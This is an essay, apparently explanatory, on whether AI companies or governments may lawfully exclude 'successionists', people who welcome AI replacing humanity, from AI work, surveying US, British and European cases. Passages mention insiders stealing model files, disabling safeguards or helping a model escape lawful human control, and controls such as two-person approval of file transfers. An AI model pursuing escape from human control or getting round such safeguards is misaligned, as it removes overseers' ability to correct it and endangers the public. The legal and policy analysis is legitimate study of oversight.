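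The definition can protect repellent beliefs. Christopher Peterson was a reverend in the World Church of the Creator, whose godless creed, Creativity, teaches white supremacy. After a newspaper published an interview with him, his employer, Wilmur Communications, demoted him from his supervisor job. The company wrote that employees could not have confidence in his objectivity when he had to compare white people with others. In *Peterson v. Wilmur Communications* (2002), a federal court in Wisconsin held that Creativity was a religion because it functioned as one in his life, and that the demotion was unlawful.

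Wilmur argued that Peterson was unfit to supervise because of how his creed suggested he would treat the people under him. The inference was plausible, but Wilmur still lost. An AI company that demoted a successionist because of what her creed implied about her future decisions would be in a similar position if a court accepted that the creed was religious.

It is far from certain that this condition would be met. *Peterson* is one trial court's decision, and other courts have treated the Ku Klux Klan as political rather than religious. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected the claim of a hospital worker who refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might do more harm than good. His belief was sincere, but it was isolated rather than part of a comprehensive view of life's deepest questions.

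Richard Sutton's remark that replacement "would be OK" would probably fail for the same reason if it stood alone. Guillaume Verdon's effective accelerationism, with its "will of the universe", looks more like a religion, as did Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to worship an AI godhead. An engineer who organized her life around the coming of such a being would have a respectable claim under Title VII, but a colleague who only found the arguments for successionism persuasive would not. Because people tend to act more consistently on attitudes they hold firmly, federal law may offer the most protection to the successionists an employer has most reason to worry about.

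Even then the company could defend itself. Title VII requires employers to accommodate a religious practice unless doing so would cause undue hardship, which since *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) has meant a substantial burden on the business. Colleagues' distaste for someone's religion does not count as a hardship. A real risk to the company's safety work might, but the company would find it hard to justify dismissing her if moving her to another team would remove the risk.

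### Companies with a mission

An AI company might answer that it exists to serve humanity and cannot do so with employees who want humanity replaced. The best precedent for this argument is *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000). According to FindLaw's summary, the Boy Scouts removed an assistant scoutmaster after learning that he was gay and a gay rights activist, and said that homosexual conduct was inconsistent with the values they taught. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor. It held that forcing them to keep him would violate their freedom to associate in order to express a message.

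A federal appeals court has since extended *Dale*'s reasoning to employment. In *Slattery v. Hochul* (2023), it allowed an anti-abortion pregnancy center to challenge a New York law that barred employers from penalizing workers for their reproductive decisions. OpenAI could make a similar argument, citing its declared belief in human control. That argument would be more convincing for a chief scientist than for an engineer unknown outside the company. A court might also doubt that a business that sells products exists mainly to express a message. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected a law firm's claim that freedom of association entitled it to refuse to consider a woman for partnership.

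*Hiring and Firing Based on Political Views* (2026), an article in the Southern California Law Review, makes the main moral argument for protecting employees, which is that the law should usually forbid employers to exclude people for their opinions. Exclusion makes it harder for people to live by their values and deepens political hostility, it argues, while employers can generally protect their own interests in less harmful ways. But the article deals with what people say outside work on topics unrelated to their jobs. A supermarket that dismissed a cashier for praising human extinction would have no good answer to this argument, whereas an AI company that dismissed an engineer for the same reason could at least say that the engineer was writing about what its product might do.

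### Devin Kim's lawsuit

American law protects employees who report a danger much more firmly than those who welcome one. Devin Kim, who joined xAI in April 2024 when it had about thirty employees, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026. In Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), his lawyers say he repeatedly warned that the company's chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs and biological weapons and that it discriminated by race. His supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly told him that "AI safety is useless" and that "AI will kill us all anyway". Ba dismissed him on 15 September 2025, the week Kim planned to present his concerns to the company's leaders.

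These are one side's allegations. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who tell a superior about something they reasonably believe to be illegal, so Kim doesn't have to persuade a court that his opinions about AI deserve protection. If he proves that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, xAI must show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

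A company can be reckless without breaking the law, so the complaint ties his warnings to statutes on weapons, discrimination and consumer protection. Section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who told the legal department only that Ba expected AI to kill everyone, because she would have reported an opinion. If she reported that the company knowingly let Grok explain bomb-making to people who planned to use the bombs, she would be describing a possible crime.

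Ba's alleged remark is also a prediction, and nothing in the complaint suggests that he looked forward to it. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Ba wanted xAI to reach superintelligence first, whatever it took. If so, a company that screened its managers for successionism would not have rejected him.

Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser at the time. The complaint says that Kim telephoned him during the dismissal meeting and that he objected immediately. Shortly before the suit, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety named Kim as its president. Hendrycks has defended one insider who acted on his convictions and called for government to block the influence of others. These positions are consistent because Kim took his concerns to his superiors instead of working around them. But section 1102.5 protects employees based on what they report, so it would equally protect a utilitarian, or a convinced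 successionist, who reported that Grok was helping someone to make anthrax.

### The five British tests

In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the engineer could rely on the Equality Act 2010. Section 10 protects any religious or philosophical belief, as well as the lack of one, and it covers applicants and new employees. Not every opinion is a philosophical belief, though. Courts and tribunals use five conditions from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a manager's convictions about climate change could qualify:

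1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief and not just an opinion based on the information now available.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, is not incompatible with human dignity and does not conflict with the fundamental rights of others.

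No British court or tribunal appears to have applied these criteria to successionism. Sutton has defended his view in public for years and would easily pass the first criterion. An engineer who professed the belief only to annoy people would fail it, and so might some of the researchers Jaron Lanier has heard talking about replacement at dinner parties without really believing in it.

The second condition separates values from forecasts. "AI will have replaced us by 2050" depends on evidence that could change with the next generation of models, so it is probably an opinion. "A better kind of mind ought to take our place" is a moral conviction. Many successionists combine the two, saying, for example, that replacement would be good if AIs turned out to feel more than humans do. The climate case suggests that a combined belief can still meet the condition. Nicholson's belief also depended on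 scientific evidence, but he thought it gave him moral duties and had changed how he lived because of it.

The future of the species is certainly weighty enough to meet the third condition, which beliefs about lesser matters have failed, including one man's devotion to Rangers Football Club. The fourth is not very demanding, since a tribunal doesn't have to find the belief correct or even sensible. Total utilitarianism, which philosophers have argued over for more than a century, would meet it, though a slogan about embracing our successors might not.

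Tribunals don't apply the fifth condition literally. If they did, successionism would seem to fail it, because it is hard to think of a belief less respectful of human dignity than the belief that all humans are replaceable, and human extinction would end everybody's rights. Maya Forstater, a researcher, lost her work at a think tank after saying that people cannot change sex. An employment tribunal held that her belief failed this condition, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021). It held that a belief can offend and shock people and still qualify, and that the condition excludes only the most extreme beliefs, those akin to Nazism or totalitarianism or that espouse violence or hatred in the gravest forms.

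After *Forstater*, much depends on how the engineer imagines humans disappearing. If she hopes that people will gradually choose to have fewer children and leave the world to their machines, a tribunal would probably protect her belief, however strange, because it involves no violence. If she thinks AIs would be right to kill people who refuse to make way, a tribunal would almost certainly not protect her belief, because it endorses killing on a scale that no dictator has attempted.

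Sutton's case is less clear. He has not called for violence, but an employer's lawyer would point out that he said "OK" in answer to a question about AIs wiping out humanity.

She could say that she hates no one and that her view applies to her as much as to everyone else. This distinguishes her from the claimant in *Thomas v Surrey and Borders Partnership NHS Foundation Trust* (2024), whose English nationalism failed the fifth condition because of its hostility to Muslims. But *Forstater* excludes grave violence as well as hatred, and a massacre harms its victims just as much when the person who approved of it didn't hate them.

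Handoverists might have trouble here because a single godlike AI that nobody could vote out sounds rather like totalitarianism. They would have a good reply if they wanted people to choose this arrangement democratically, but not if they wanted a company to impose it.

### When a British employer may object to the posts

An employer can sometimes penalize someone for how she expresses a protected belief. A secondary school dismissed its employee Kristie Higgs after she shared Facebook posts attacking how primary schools taught children about same-sex marriage and gender. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer discriminates unlawfully if it dismisses someone merely because she expressed a protected belief that it or other people found offensive. To defend the dismissal, the employer has to show that she expressed the belief in an objectionable way and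 that dismissing her was a proportionate response.

The school failed to justify dismissing Higgs. Some of the language in her posts was insulting, but she had mostly copied it from others. Her account did not mention the school, and the people who dismissed her did not believe she would let her views affect her work with pupils.

If the belief qualified for protection, an AI company could not dismiss the engineer under *Higgs* for a calm essay on why machines should replace humans. It could object if she told a colleague that his children were obsolete. Bad publicity alone would not justify dismissal, and the company would have to consider milder measures, such as asking her to make clear that she was not speaking for it.

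A company's best argument would be that it sincerely feared a successionist employee would judge a dangerous model too leniently, whereas nobody thought Higgs would mistreat a pupil. The company would need grounds for thinking this about her in particular, and it would have to explain why it couldn't move her to other work. Under British law, it could therefore justify barring her from a sensitive role much more easily than dismissing her.

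Schedule 9 of the Equality Act lets an employer require a protected characteristic where the nature of the work makes it an occupational requirement and applying that requirement is proportionate. Because section 10 also protects the lack of a belief, a company could argue that the people who decide whether to release a powerful model must not be successionists. This argument is untested, and it would be very hard to extend to a whole workforce.

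### Political opinions and employers' beliefs in Europe

If a tribunal decided that her belief was political rather than philosophical, she might still have a claim for unfair dismissal. Arthur Redfearn drove a bus for disabled passengers in Bradford, most of them of Asian origin. His employer dismissed him in 2004 after he won a council seat for the far-right British National Party, although nobody had complained about his work. He had not been in the job long enough to claim unfair dismissal. In *Redfearn v United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by four votes to three that Britain had violated his freedom of association by leaving him without a remedy.

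Parliament responded in 2013 by removing the qualifying period for people whose employers dismiss them mainly for their political opinions or affiliation. Other employees have had to wait two years, a period due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027. People like Redfearn can now get a hearing, but they may still lose, because an employer can argue that the dismissal was reasonable. Redfearn's employer had feared that his presence would make passengers anxious and cause trouble. An AI company would presumably argue that an engineer who believes AI should replace humanity poses a greater risk.

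Elsewhere in Europe, the answer depends on the country. European Union law forbids employers to discriminate on grounds of religion or belief, and *Hiring and Firing Based on Political Views* notes that many European countries also have statutes against discrimination for political beliefs. Some of these laws exempt certain employers or exclude speech that advocates violence, so they might not protect a successionist who calls for it.

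EU law also has a special rule for churches and other organizations whose ethos is based on religion or belief. They may require employees to share that belief, within limits that the Court of Justice of the European Union set in *Egenberger* (2018). Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church, applied to a German Protestant charity for a job writing a report on racial discrimination. The charity wanted a church member and did not interview her. The Court held that such a requirement must be genuine, legitimate and justified by the nature of the job or the setting in which the employee does it, and that national courts must be able to check this. Germany's Federal Labor Court then awarded her compensation. In 2025, Germany's Constitutional Court accepted the European test but overturned that judgment for giving too little weight to the church's right to run its own affairs.

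No court has decided whether an AI company can have an ethos of this kind. A company that calls human control its core belief might try to claim one, though judges may suspect that its main purpose is to sell software. If it succeeded, it would still have to show how the belief relates to each job. It could probably require its head of safety to want humanity to survive, but it would struggle to justify the same requirement for cafeteria staff.

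## May a government exclude people from AI work for their views?

Private American companies can often fire successionists, but a law requiring all companies to do so would have to comply with the First Amendment.

Suppose Congress made it a crime for anyone who "favors the replacement of humanity" to work at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. No American measure yet appears to vet AI developers' staff for their beliefs. But Dan Hendrycks suggested in AI Frontiers that government might block utilitarians' influence inside these companies. A law like this would be the bluntest way to attempt something similar.

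The statute would clearly be viewpoint discrimination, which means treating people worse for an opinion they hold or express. It would exclude an engineer for welcoming humanity's replacement but not for dreading it. American courts presume that such laws are unconstitutional, and the government normally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more freedom than necessary. Preventing human extinction is about as compelling as an interest can be, so the dispute would be over whether Congress needed to exclude people for an opinion. Most of the relevant precedents date from the Cold War, when Congress and the states tried to keep Communists out of union leadership, schools and defense plants.

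### The oath that split the Court

The best precedent for the government is the Supreme Court's *American Communications Assn. v. Douds* (1950). Under a 1947 law, a union could use the federal agency that runs union elections only if each of its officers swore in writing that he was not a Communist Party member and did not believe in overthrowing the US government by force or other illegal means. Congress wanted to prevent political strikes, which it thought Communist union leaders called on the party's orders. Its main example was a 1941 strike at a Milwaukee factory that made vital materials for the defense program.

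Chief Justice Fred Vinson would have upheld the whole oath. He compared union leaders to employees of firms that underwrite securities, whom federal law kept off the boards of national banks without Congress having to prove that all of them would abuse the position. He also thought a belief in violent revolution mattered much more in "a general with five hundred thousand men at his command" than in a village constable. He argued that Congress could make the President's Secret Service guards swear that they did not believe in assassinating him. In his view, the First Amendment lets a man believe what he likes, but it does not require "that he be permitted to be the keeper of the arsenal".

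A lawyer defending the AI statute would quote this at length, because in it a judge makes the fitness argument. She would probably leave out that Vinson relied on a 1943 decision upholding a wartime curfew for Japanese Americans. He reasoned that if ancestry could sometimes justify an inference about what people would do, so could the beliefs they had chosen.

Even Vinson read the oath narrowly, as covering only people who held violent overthrow "as an objective, not merely a prophecy". If courts read the AI statute the same way, it would not apply to people who expect AI to replace humanity but wish it wouldn't. Richard Sutton would be a harder case, because he has predicted succession and advised people not to resist it.

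Justice Robert Jackson accepted the part of the oath about party membership, because joining a party is an act. He thought Congress had no power over a belief that had never led to an act. He pointed out that political strikes were legal, so Congress was penalizing people for contemplating something they were free to do. Much of what a successionist might do at an AI company is legal too, such as arguing for an earlier release or for giving models more independence.

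Jackson also worried about proof. Lying under oath is perjury, so a jury might have to decide whether a man had honestly reported his own beliefs. If Congress enforced the AI statute through an oath, an engineer who signed it in March and praised digital minds in June could be tried over what he believed in March. Vinson replied that juries infer people's intentions from their words and conduct every day. But juries usually make those inferences when they are judging something the person has done.

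Justice Felix Frankfurter objected that the oath was too vague. He didn't see how ordinary people could swear that a method was constitutional when the Court often decided such questions by a single vote. He also feared conscientious people would refuse to sign. The phrase "favors the replacement of humanity" is no clearer. It might cover someone who hopes people will upload their minds to computers, or a philosopher who would accept human extinction a million years from now.

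Three justices did not participate in *Douds*, and the other six split evenly over the part about belief. Two of the absent justices voted four weeks later in *Osman v. Douds* (1950), and the Court split 4–4. A tie leaves the lower court's judgment standing but sets no precedent. So even at the height of the fear of Communism, the government did not win a majority for an oath about belief alone.

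### From membership to intent

Congress later replaced the oath with a law that made it a crime for Communist Party members to hold union office. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck it down, five to four, as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. The majority held that Congress could bar anyone with characteristics that made them likely to start political strikes, but had to let courts decide who had those characteristics. The government argued that the law prevented harm and therefore didn't punish anyone. The majority rejected this because prisons prevent harm too. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the decision had obviously overruled *Douds*.

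The AI statute describes an opinion and names no group, so it might survive this objection. A ban on "effective altruists" would be much more vulnerable. The government had also argued that party membership was just shorthand for being dangerous. The majority answered that people who join a party rarely accept all its principles, which is also true of people who call themselves utilitarians.

Barbara Elfbrandt, an Arizona teacher and a Quaker, refused to take a state loyalty oath because she could not tell what it meant. Under the accompanying law, employees who took the oath could lose their jobs and be prosecuted for perjury if they knowingly belonged to the Communist Party or any other organization whose purposes included violently overthrowing the government. In *Elfbrandt v. Russell* (1966), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the state could not penalize members who knew about an organization's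 illegal aims but had no "specific intent" to further them. The majority asked whether a teacher could safely attend a Pugwash conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons. If Congress penalized people for associating with successionists, an AI researcher might similarly wonder whether it was safe to attend a workshop on digital minds.

A year later, in *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court applied this rule to New York, which treated party membership as evidence that a person was unfit to teach in its public schools. The Court also rejected the older idea that a government can make people give up constitutional rights in return for a public job. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Tom Clark argued in dissent that a public servant's duties allow the government to inquire into his fitness.

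Government lawyers would say that the AI statute avoids the problem in these cases because it applies only to people who personally favor replacement, whereas Elfbrandt might have belonged to an organization without sharing its aims. But the missing intent in *Elfbrandt* was an intent to further illegal action. An engineer can want AI to replace humanity without planning to break any law to achieve this, just as a socialist can want the state to own every factory without planning to seize one.

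### The machinist at the shipyard

The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Robel* (1967), because it concerned a private company doing work that national security depended on. Eugene Robel, a Communist Party member, had worked as a machinist at Todd Shipyards in Seattle for more than ten years, apparently without hiding his membership or causing trouble. In August 1962 the Secretary of Defense designated the shipyard a "defense facility", which made it a crime for him to keep working there. He stayed, and prosecutors charged him with an offense that carried up to five years in prison.

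Chief Justice Earl Warren agreed that the government had a substantial interest in preventing sabotage and espionage. He held the law unconstitutional anyway, because it applied to every member regardless of whether he was active, knew about the party's illegal aims, agreed with them or held a sensitive job. Warren found it ironic that Congress would defend the nation by giving up one of the freedoms that made it worth defending. A government that excluded people from AI work could answer that nobody will have any freedom if humanity dies out, and that Robel could not have caused that from the shipyard.

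The AI statute has most of the same defects. It treats a company's receptionist like its chief scientist, and it applies regardless of whether a person would ever act on the opinion. It is worse in one respect, because it could apply to a successionist who belongs to no organization, whereas Robel belonged to one that a federal board had found to be under foreign control.

The majority asked only whether Congress had chosen a constitutional way to pursue its goal, and refused to weigh national security against freedom of association. It said that Congress had to use means with a "less drastic" effect on First Amendment freedoms. This approach helps successionists a great deal, because an engineer would always lose if a court weighed one career against the survival of the species. When a court asks about less drastic means, the government has to explain why it can't just require two people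 to approve every transfer of a model's files.

However, Warren wrote that Congress could close sensitive positions in defense industries to people "who would use such positions to disrupt the production of defense materials". By analogy, Congress could keep people out of sensitive AI jobs if they would use those jobs to switch off a dangerous model's safeguards. But it would need evidence that a particular person would do this. An opinion about the far future is weak evidence, since few people with radical opinions seem to act on them.

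Justice William Brennan agreed that the government should lose but was more sympathetic to its aim. He thought some defense facilities might be so essential that Congress could exclude every party member from them. He objected that Congress had let the Secretary of Defense decide which facilities to cover, without setting a meaningful standard or giving workers a way to contest the decision. The definition of a facility could include almost any workplace in the country.

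Brennan's opinion probably offers the best basis for saving the AI statute. Congress could meet his objection by defining "frontier AI company" itself and limiting the definition to the few that train the most powerful models. But no other justice joined his opinion, and he also noted that the Defense Department had individually screened about three million contractor employees by 1956. Given that record, the government would have trouble arguing that a few AI companies have too many employees to assess one by one.

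### Praising humanity's replacement

Congress might try to bar people from AI work for advocating replacement, since statements are easier to prove than beliefs. The Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) makes this difficult. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence to achieve political change, based on a speech he gave at a rally. The Court reversed his conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if he intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. It had already distinguished the "mere abstract teaching" that violence is morally right from preparing a group to commit it.

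Sutton's advice about succession is far from incitement, because it doesn't call on anyone to break the law. Even an engineer who told a conference that somebody should someday steal an AI and set it free would probably be within her rights, since she would not be inciting imminent crime. But if she asked a colleague to copy the AI's files for her on Friday, she would be soliciting a specific crime, and the First Amendment doesn't protect that.

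Losing access to one kind of job is a milder penalty than prison, and the government could argue that this distinguishes the AI statute from the law in *Brandenburg*. But *Keyishian* and *Robel* were both about jobs, and the people who had lost or risked losing them still won. The AI statute also threatens prison.

### When the government is the employer

The government has more freedom when it chooses its own staff. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board had fired a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for writing to a newspaper to criticize how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him and told courts to weigh a public employee's interest in speaking as a citizen about matters of public concern against the government's interest in providing services efficiently.

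This kind of weighing protected Ardith McPherson, a clerk in a Texas constable's office. When she heard in 1981 that someone had shot President Reagan, she told a colleague, "If they go for him again, I hope they get him." The constable fired her. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he had violated her rights. She had made the remark in a private conversation about Reagan's policies, and nobody showed that it had disrupted the office. The majority also saw little danger in her opinion because she typed data into a computer and didn't carry a gun or help enforce the law. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought no law enforcement agency should have to let an employee "ride with the cops and cheer for the robbers".

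This ruling could protect a typist at a federal office that tests AI models if she told a colleague that she hoped AI would replace humanity. It probably would not protect the official who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, because his superiors would have reason to doubt his judgment on the question they hired him to answer, and the public might stop trusting the office's reports. Vinson's comparison of the general with the constable remains useful when the government is the employer, even though his view of the oath never won a majority.

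Senior public employees don't automatically lose this protection. In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), a new Democratic public defender in Rockland County, New York, wanted to dismiss two assistants because they were Republicans. The Supreme Court held that the employer has to show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job well, even if the job is labeled "policymaking". A governor may need speechwriters who share his politics, but a state university's football coach doesn't need to belong to a particular party, even though he makes policy. The assistants' duty was to their clients, so party affiliation wasn't an appropriate requirement for their jobs either.

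*Branti* dealt with party loyalty, but the same reasoning would let a president require his chief adviser on AI to want humanity to stay in charge. That requirement would be harder to justify for the person who runs the testing office's computers, however senior she is. Neither kind of case gives Congress the same freedom over private companies, whose engineers do not work for the government.

### Pressure on companies

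Even without a statute, officials might pressure AI companies to exclude successionists. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) limits such pressure. According to the National Rifle Association, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce companies in order to punish or suppress views they dislike.

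A senator who says that no decent AI company would employ a successionist is therefore exercising her own freedom of speech. A regulator who hints that a company will get its license sooner if a certain researcher leaves is doing roughly what the NRA accused Vullo of doing. If Congress rewrote the hypothetical statute as a licensing condition, the objections from *Robel* would still apply.

The government has more discretion in procurement, because it can decide what it buys and who works on it. It could vet the people assigned to a secret military contract without imposing conditions on the company's other employees. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended *Pickering* balancing to independent contractors, which suggests that courts would consider the work in question. But the government can't use its money to control what people say outside the work it funds. In *Agency for International Development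 v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that American groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A requirement that any AI company selling software to the government declare its opposition to successionism would face the same objection.

Voluntary agreements are the hardest to judge. If several AI companies promised the White House that they would keep successionists out of sensitive roles, and each could refuse without consequences, the First Amendment would probably not apply. But companies that depend on the government for contracts and permits may not feel free to refuse. Under *Vullo*, a court would look at how officials phrased the request, what power they had over the companies, and whether they mentioned any consequences of refusing.

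An engineer who lost her job because of an improper threat might still get nothing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away people who said officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts, because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals. An AI company also has its own reasons to fire a successionist, such as avoiding bad publicity. In 2025, a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

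### Dorothea Vogt and the duty of loyalty

The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Vogt v. Germany* (1995). Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a state secondary school in Lower Saxony and was an active member of the German Communist Party, which was legal. The authorities dismissed her in the 1980s for breaching German civil servants' duty of loyalty to the constitution. The court ruled by ten votes to nine that the dismissal had violated her freedoms of expression and association.

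The judges accepted that Germany could demand loyalty, given how the Weimar Republic had collapsed. But they objected that the duty was absolute, applying equally to every civil servant, whatever the job, and in private life as well. Vogt's work was good, and nobody had shown that she tried to indoctrinate her pupils. Teaching German and French posed no security risk. Dismissal was also a very severe penalty for a schoolteacher, because nearly all teaching jobs in Germany were in state schools.

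The majority in *Robel* declined to do this kind of weighing, and the results of such weighing would depend heavily on the role. A European ban that covered every job at every frontier AI company would closely resemble the German rule, especially for researchers who can't practice their profession anywhere else. But a rule that applied only to people who control a dangerous model would be easier to defend than Vogt's dismissal, because their work does pose a security risk. The European judges also distinguished her case from two 1986 rulings against people whom Germany had refused permanent civil service posts. At least in the civil service, then, a state had more freedom to reject a candidate than to dismiss someone it had already accepted.

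### A statute that might survive

In the United States, Congress could make the ban more likely to survive in court by limiting it to a short list of positions, such as those with the power to copy a frontier model or switch off its safeguards. It could also specify, as Vinson did, that the ban covers only people who hold replacement as an objective. This version would have some support from *Douds* and from Brennan's opinion in *Robel*. The current Court might also defer to the government about the danger. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice about peaceful methods. But it stressed that Americans remained free to praise those groups and even to join them, so the decision offers little support for a law that targets an opinion. The narrower ban would probably still fail, because it would exclude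 a philosopher who favors replacement but would never act to bring it about.

The version with the best chance would drop the words "favors the replacement of humanity". It would close the listed positions to anyone who intends to use them to steal a model, disable its safeguards or help it escape lawful human control. It would apply equally to a successionist, a foreign spy and someone who wanted to sell the model to pay off debts, whatever their reasons. Someone independent would decide each case on evidence about the individual, who could see that evidence and appeal.

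Congress could add a promise about conduct. EBSCO's *Loyalty oaths and the Supreme Court* explains that the First Amendment doesn't rule out every loyalty oath. In *Cole v. Richardson* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts oath in which public employees promised to oppose the violent or illegal overthrow of the government. The Court read this as a promise not to use illegal means rather than a statement of belief. An AI engineer could likewise promise not to help a model evade its controls, and a successionist could sign this honestly if he meant to keep his word. However, the precedent comes from public employment, and courts might hesitate to extend it to private companies.

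Successionist beliefs could still come up at a hearing. Courts allow prosecutors to use a defendant's statements as evidence of motive or intent, so if an engineer had tried to get around the controls on a model's files, an official could consider whether her posts helped explain why. Without that attempt, or some other sign of what she planned to do, the posts would show only that she held an opinion. Excluding her for it would bring back the constitutional problem that Congress had redrafted the statute to avoid.

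## How do other dangerous or high-trust roles treat disqualifying views?

American courts are more comfortable with judging individuals than with banning opinions. For decades, several institutions have assessed individuals for dangerous or high-trust work, and some have asked candidates about their convictions. None designed these assessments with successionism in mind, but anyone designing a similar test for AI companies can learn from their methods.

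| Role | What examiners look at | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons duty | Health, debts, drug use, conduct, allegiance, attitude toward the duty | The commander or another certifying official | A second official reviews every removal |
| Security clearance | Thirteen areas of a person's life, from allegiance to alcohol | A government agency | A panel inside the government, and very rarely a court |
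| Work with dangerous pathogens | Mainly criminal, immigration and terrorism records | Federal officials, after an FBI check | Review by the same department |
| Juror in a death penalty case | Whether views on the death penalty would interfere with the job | The trial judge | The defendant can appeal, but the juror can't |
| Lawyer | Honesty, past conduct and sometimes beliefs | A character committee | The state's highest court |

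### Nuclear weapons duty

People who handle US nuclear weapons must first pass the Personnel Reliability Program. The program's manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), requires them to be dependable and competent, cope well with emergencies, and have sound judgment and allegiance to the United States. They must also have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

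The manual doesn't explain what a positive attitude is. Nearly all its detailed guidance concerns health and conduct, such as unpaid debts, drinking, crime, sexual harassment and misuse of computers. Anyone who has ever taken a drug that can cause flashbacks is disqualified, as is anyone whose reliability the certifying official has lost confidence in. The second ground is vague enough to cover an unwelcome opinion.

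The scheme applies to as few jobs as possible, so missile crews need certification but a unit's cooks and clerks do not. An official who removes someone must give written reasons within 15 working days, and the person can return if the problem goes away.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that some check stopped a president from ordering a launch on a whim.

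The Air Force took Hering off the course. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts that the Air Force considered the answer beyond his "need to know". He replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being", and that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders. A Board of Inquiry recommended his discharge. After two years of appeals, he left the Air Force and became a truck driver.

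The Air Force had some reason to worry. Deterrence depends on crews launching when the president orders it, and an officer who wanted to investigate each order first could not do that job. Hering said decades later that perhaps he was "not a good match" for it. But he had not refused an order, and his question exposed a gap in the safeguards. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, considers the Pentagon's rules for checking nuclear crews' state of mind reasonable but found no similar rules for the president.

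Screening the crews also did nothing about flaws in the machinery. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, told a Slate writer that he had worked out how to launch at least 150 missiles by himself.

Two other officers took the Air Force to court and won. One was Lieutenant John VanderMolen, whose instructor in Illinois told his class in 1970 that anyone with qualms about nuclear weapons should speak up. VanderMolen said he had moral and religious objections. A colonel assured him that leaving the course would not hurt his career, except that he could no longer handle nuclear weapons. The Air Force then withheld his promotion and, in 1971, discharged him. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered his reinstatement in *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (1977) because the discharge relied on a hearing at which he had no lawyer and nobody made a transcript.

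In January 1981, Captain Larry Tilley, an Air Force officer who hadn't volunteered for missile duty, objected to using nuclear weapons offensively. He then learned that an unprovoked first strike was against US policy and said he could turn the launch key. The Air Force removed him from missile duty anyway and discharged him that November. The U.S. Claims Court (1989) left the removal to the military's discretion, because missile duty doesn't allow for hesitation, but held that the discharge was unlawful. Under Air Force regulations, officers had to report doubts like his and were not to be punished for being disqualified. Without that protection, the court reasoned, officers who wanted to stay in the service would be unlikely to admit to a moral objection.

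An AI company could offer its staff the same bargain. If a researcher realized she might hesitate to shut down a model because she thought it could suffer, she would tell her manager and move to other work at the same pay. But she would be unwise to speak up unless she trusted the company, and the Air Force's record is not encouraging. By its own count, it discharged 49 missile officers on similar grounds in seven years. Tilley could at least sue, because the regulations bound the Air Force. An AI company's promise might give her little protection unless it was in her contract.

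### Security clearances

An AI engineer who works on a secret military project needs a security clearance, which officials currently grant or deny under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The first of the thirteen headings is allegiance to the United States. The guidelines state that "there is no positive test for allegiance," so officials look for warning signs. These include advocating sabotage or terrorism, sympathizing with people who use illegal means to influence the government, and putting another country's interests above those of the United States. Involvement that was brief and arose from curiosity or academic interest counts in a person's favor.

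A successionist would probably pass the allegiance section of the clearance rules. He may put the interests of future machines above those of the United States, but machines are not a country, and praising digital minds in an essay is not advocating sabotage. Henderson (2019), a commentator on clearance rules, interprets the section as being about unlawful speech and action.

The rest of the process gives officials more freedom. They must consider the "whole person" by weighing all reliable information about someone's past and present, good and bad, and then make a commonsense judgment. They must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. This approach is fairer than a blanket rule because twenty years of careful work can outweigh one strange opinion. But it also lets an official who dislikes the opinion describe it as poor judgment. The guidelines prohibit discrimination based on race,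 religion, sex and several other characteristics, but they don't list political or philosophical opinions.

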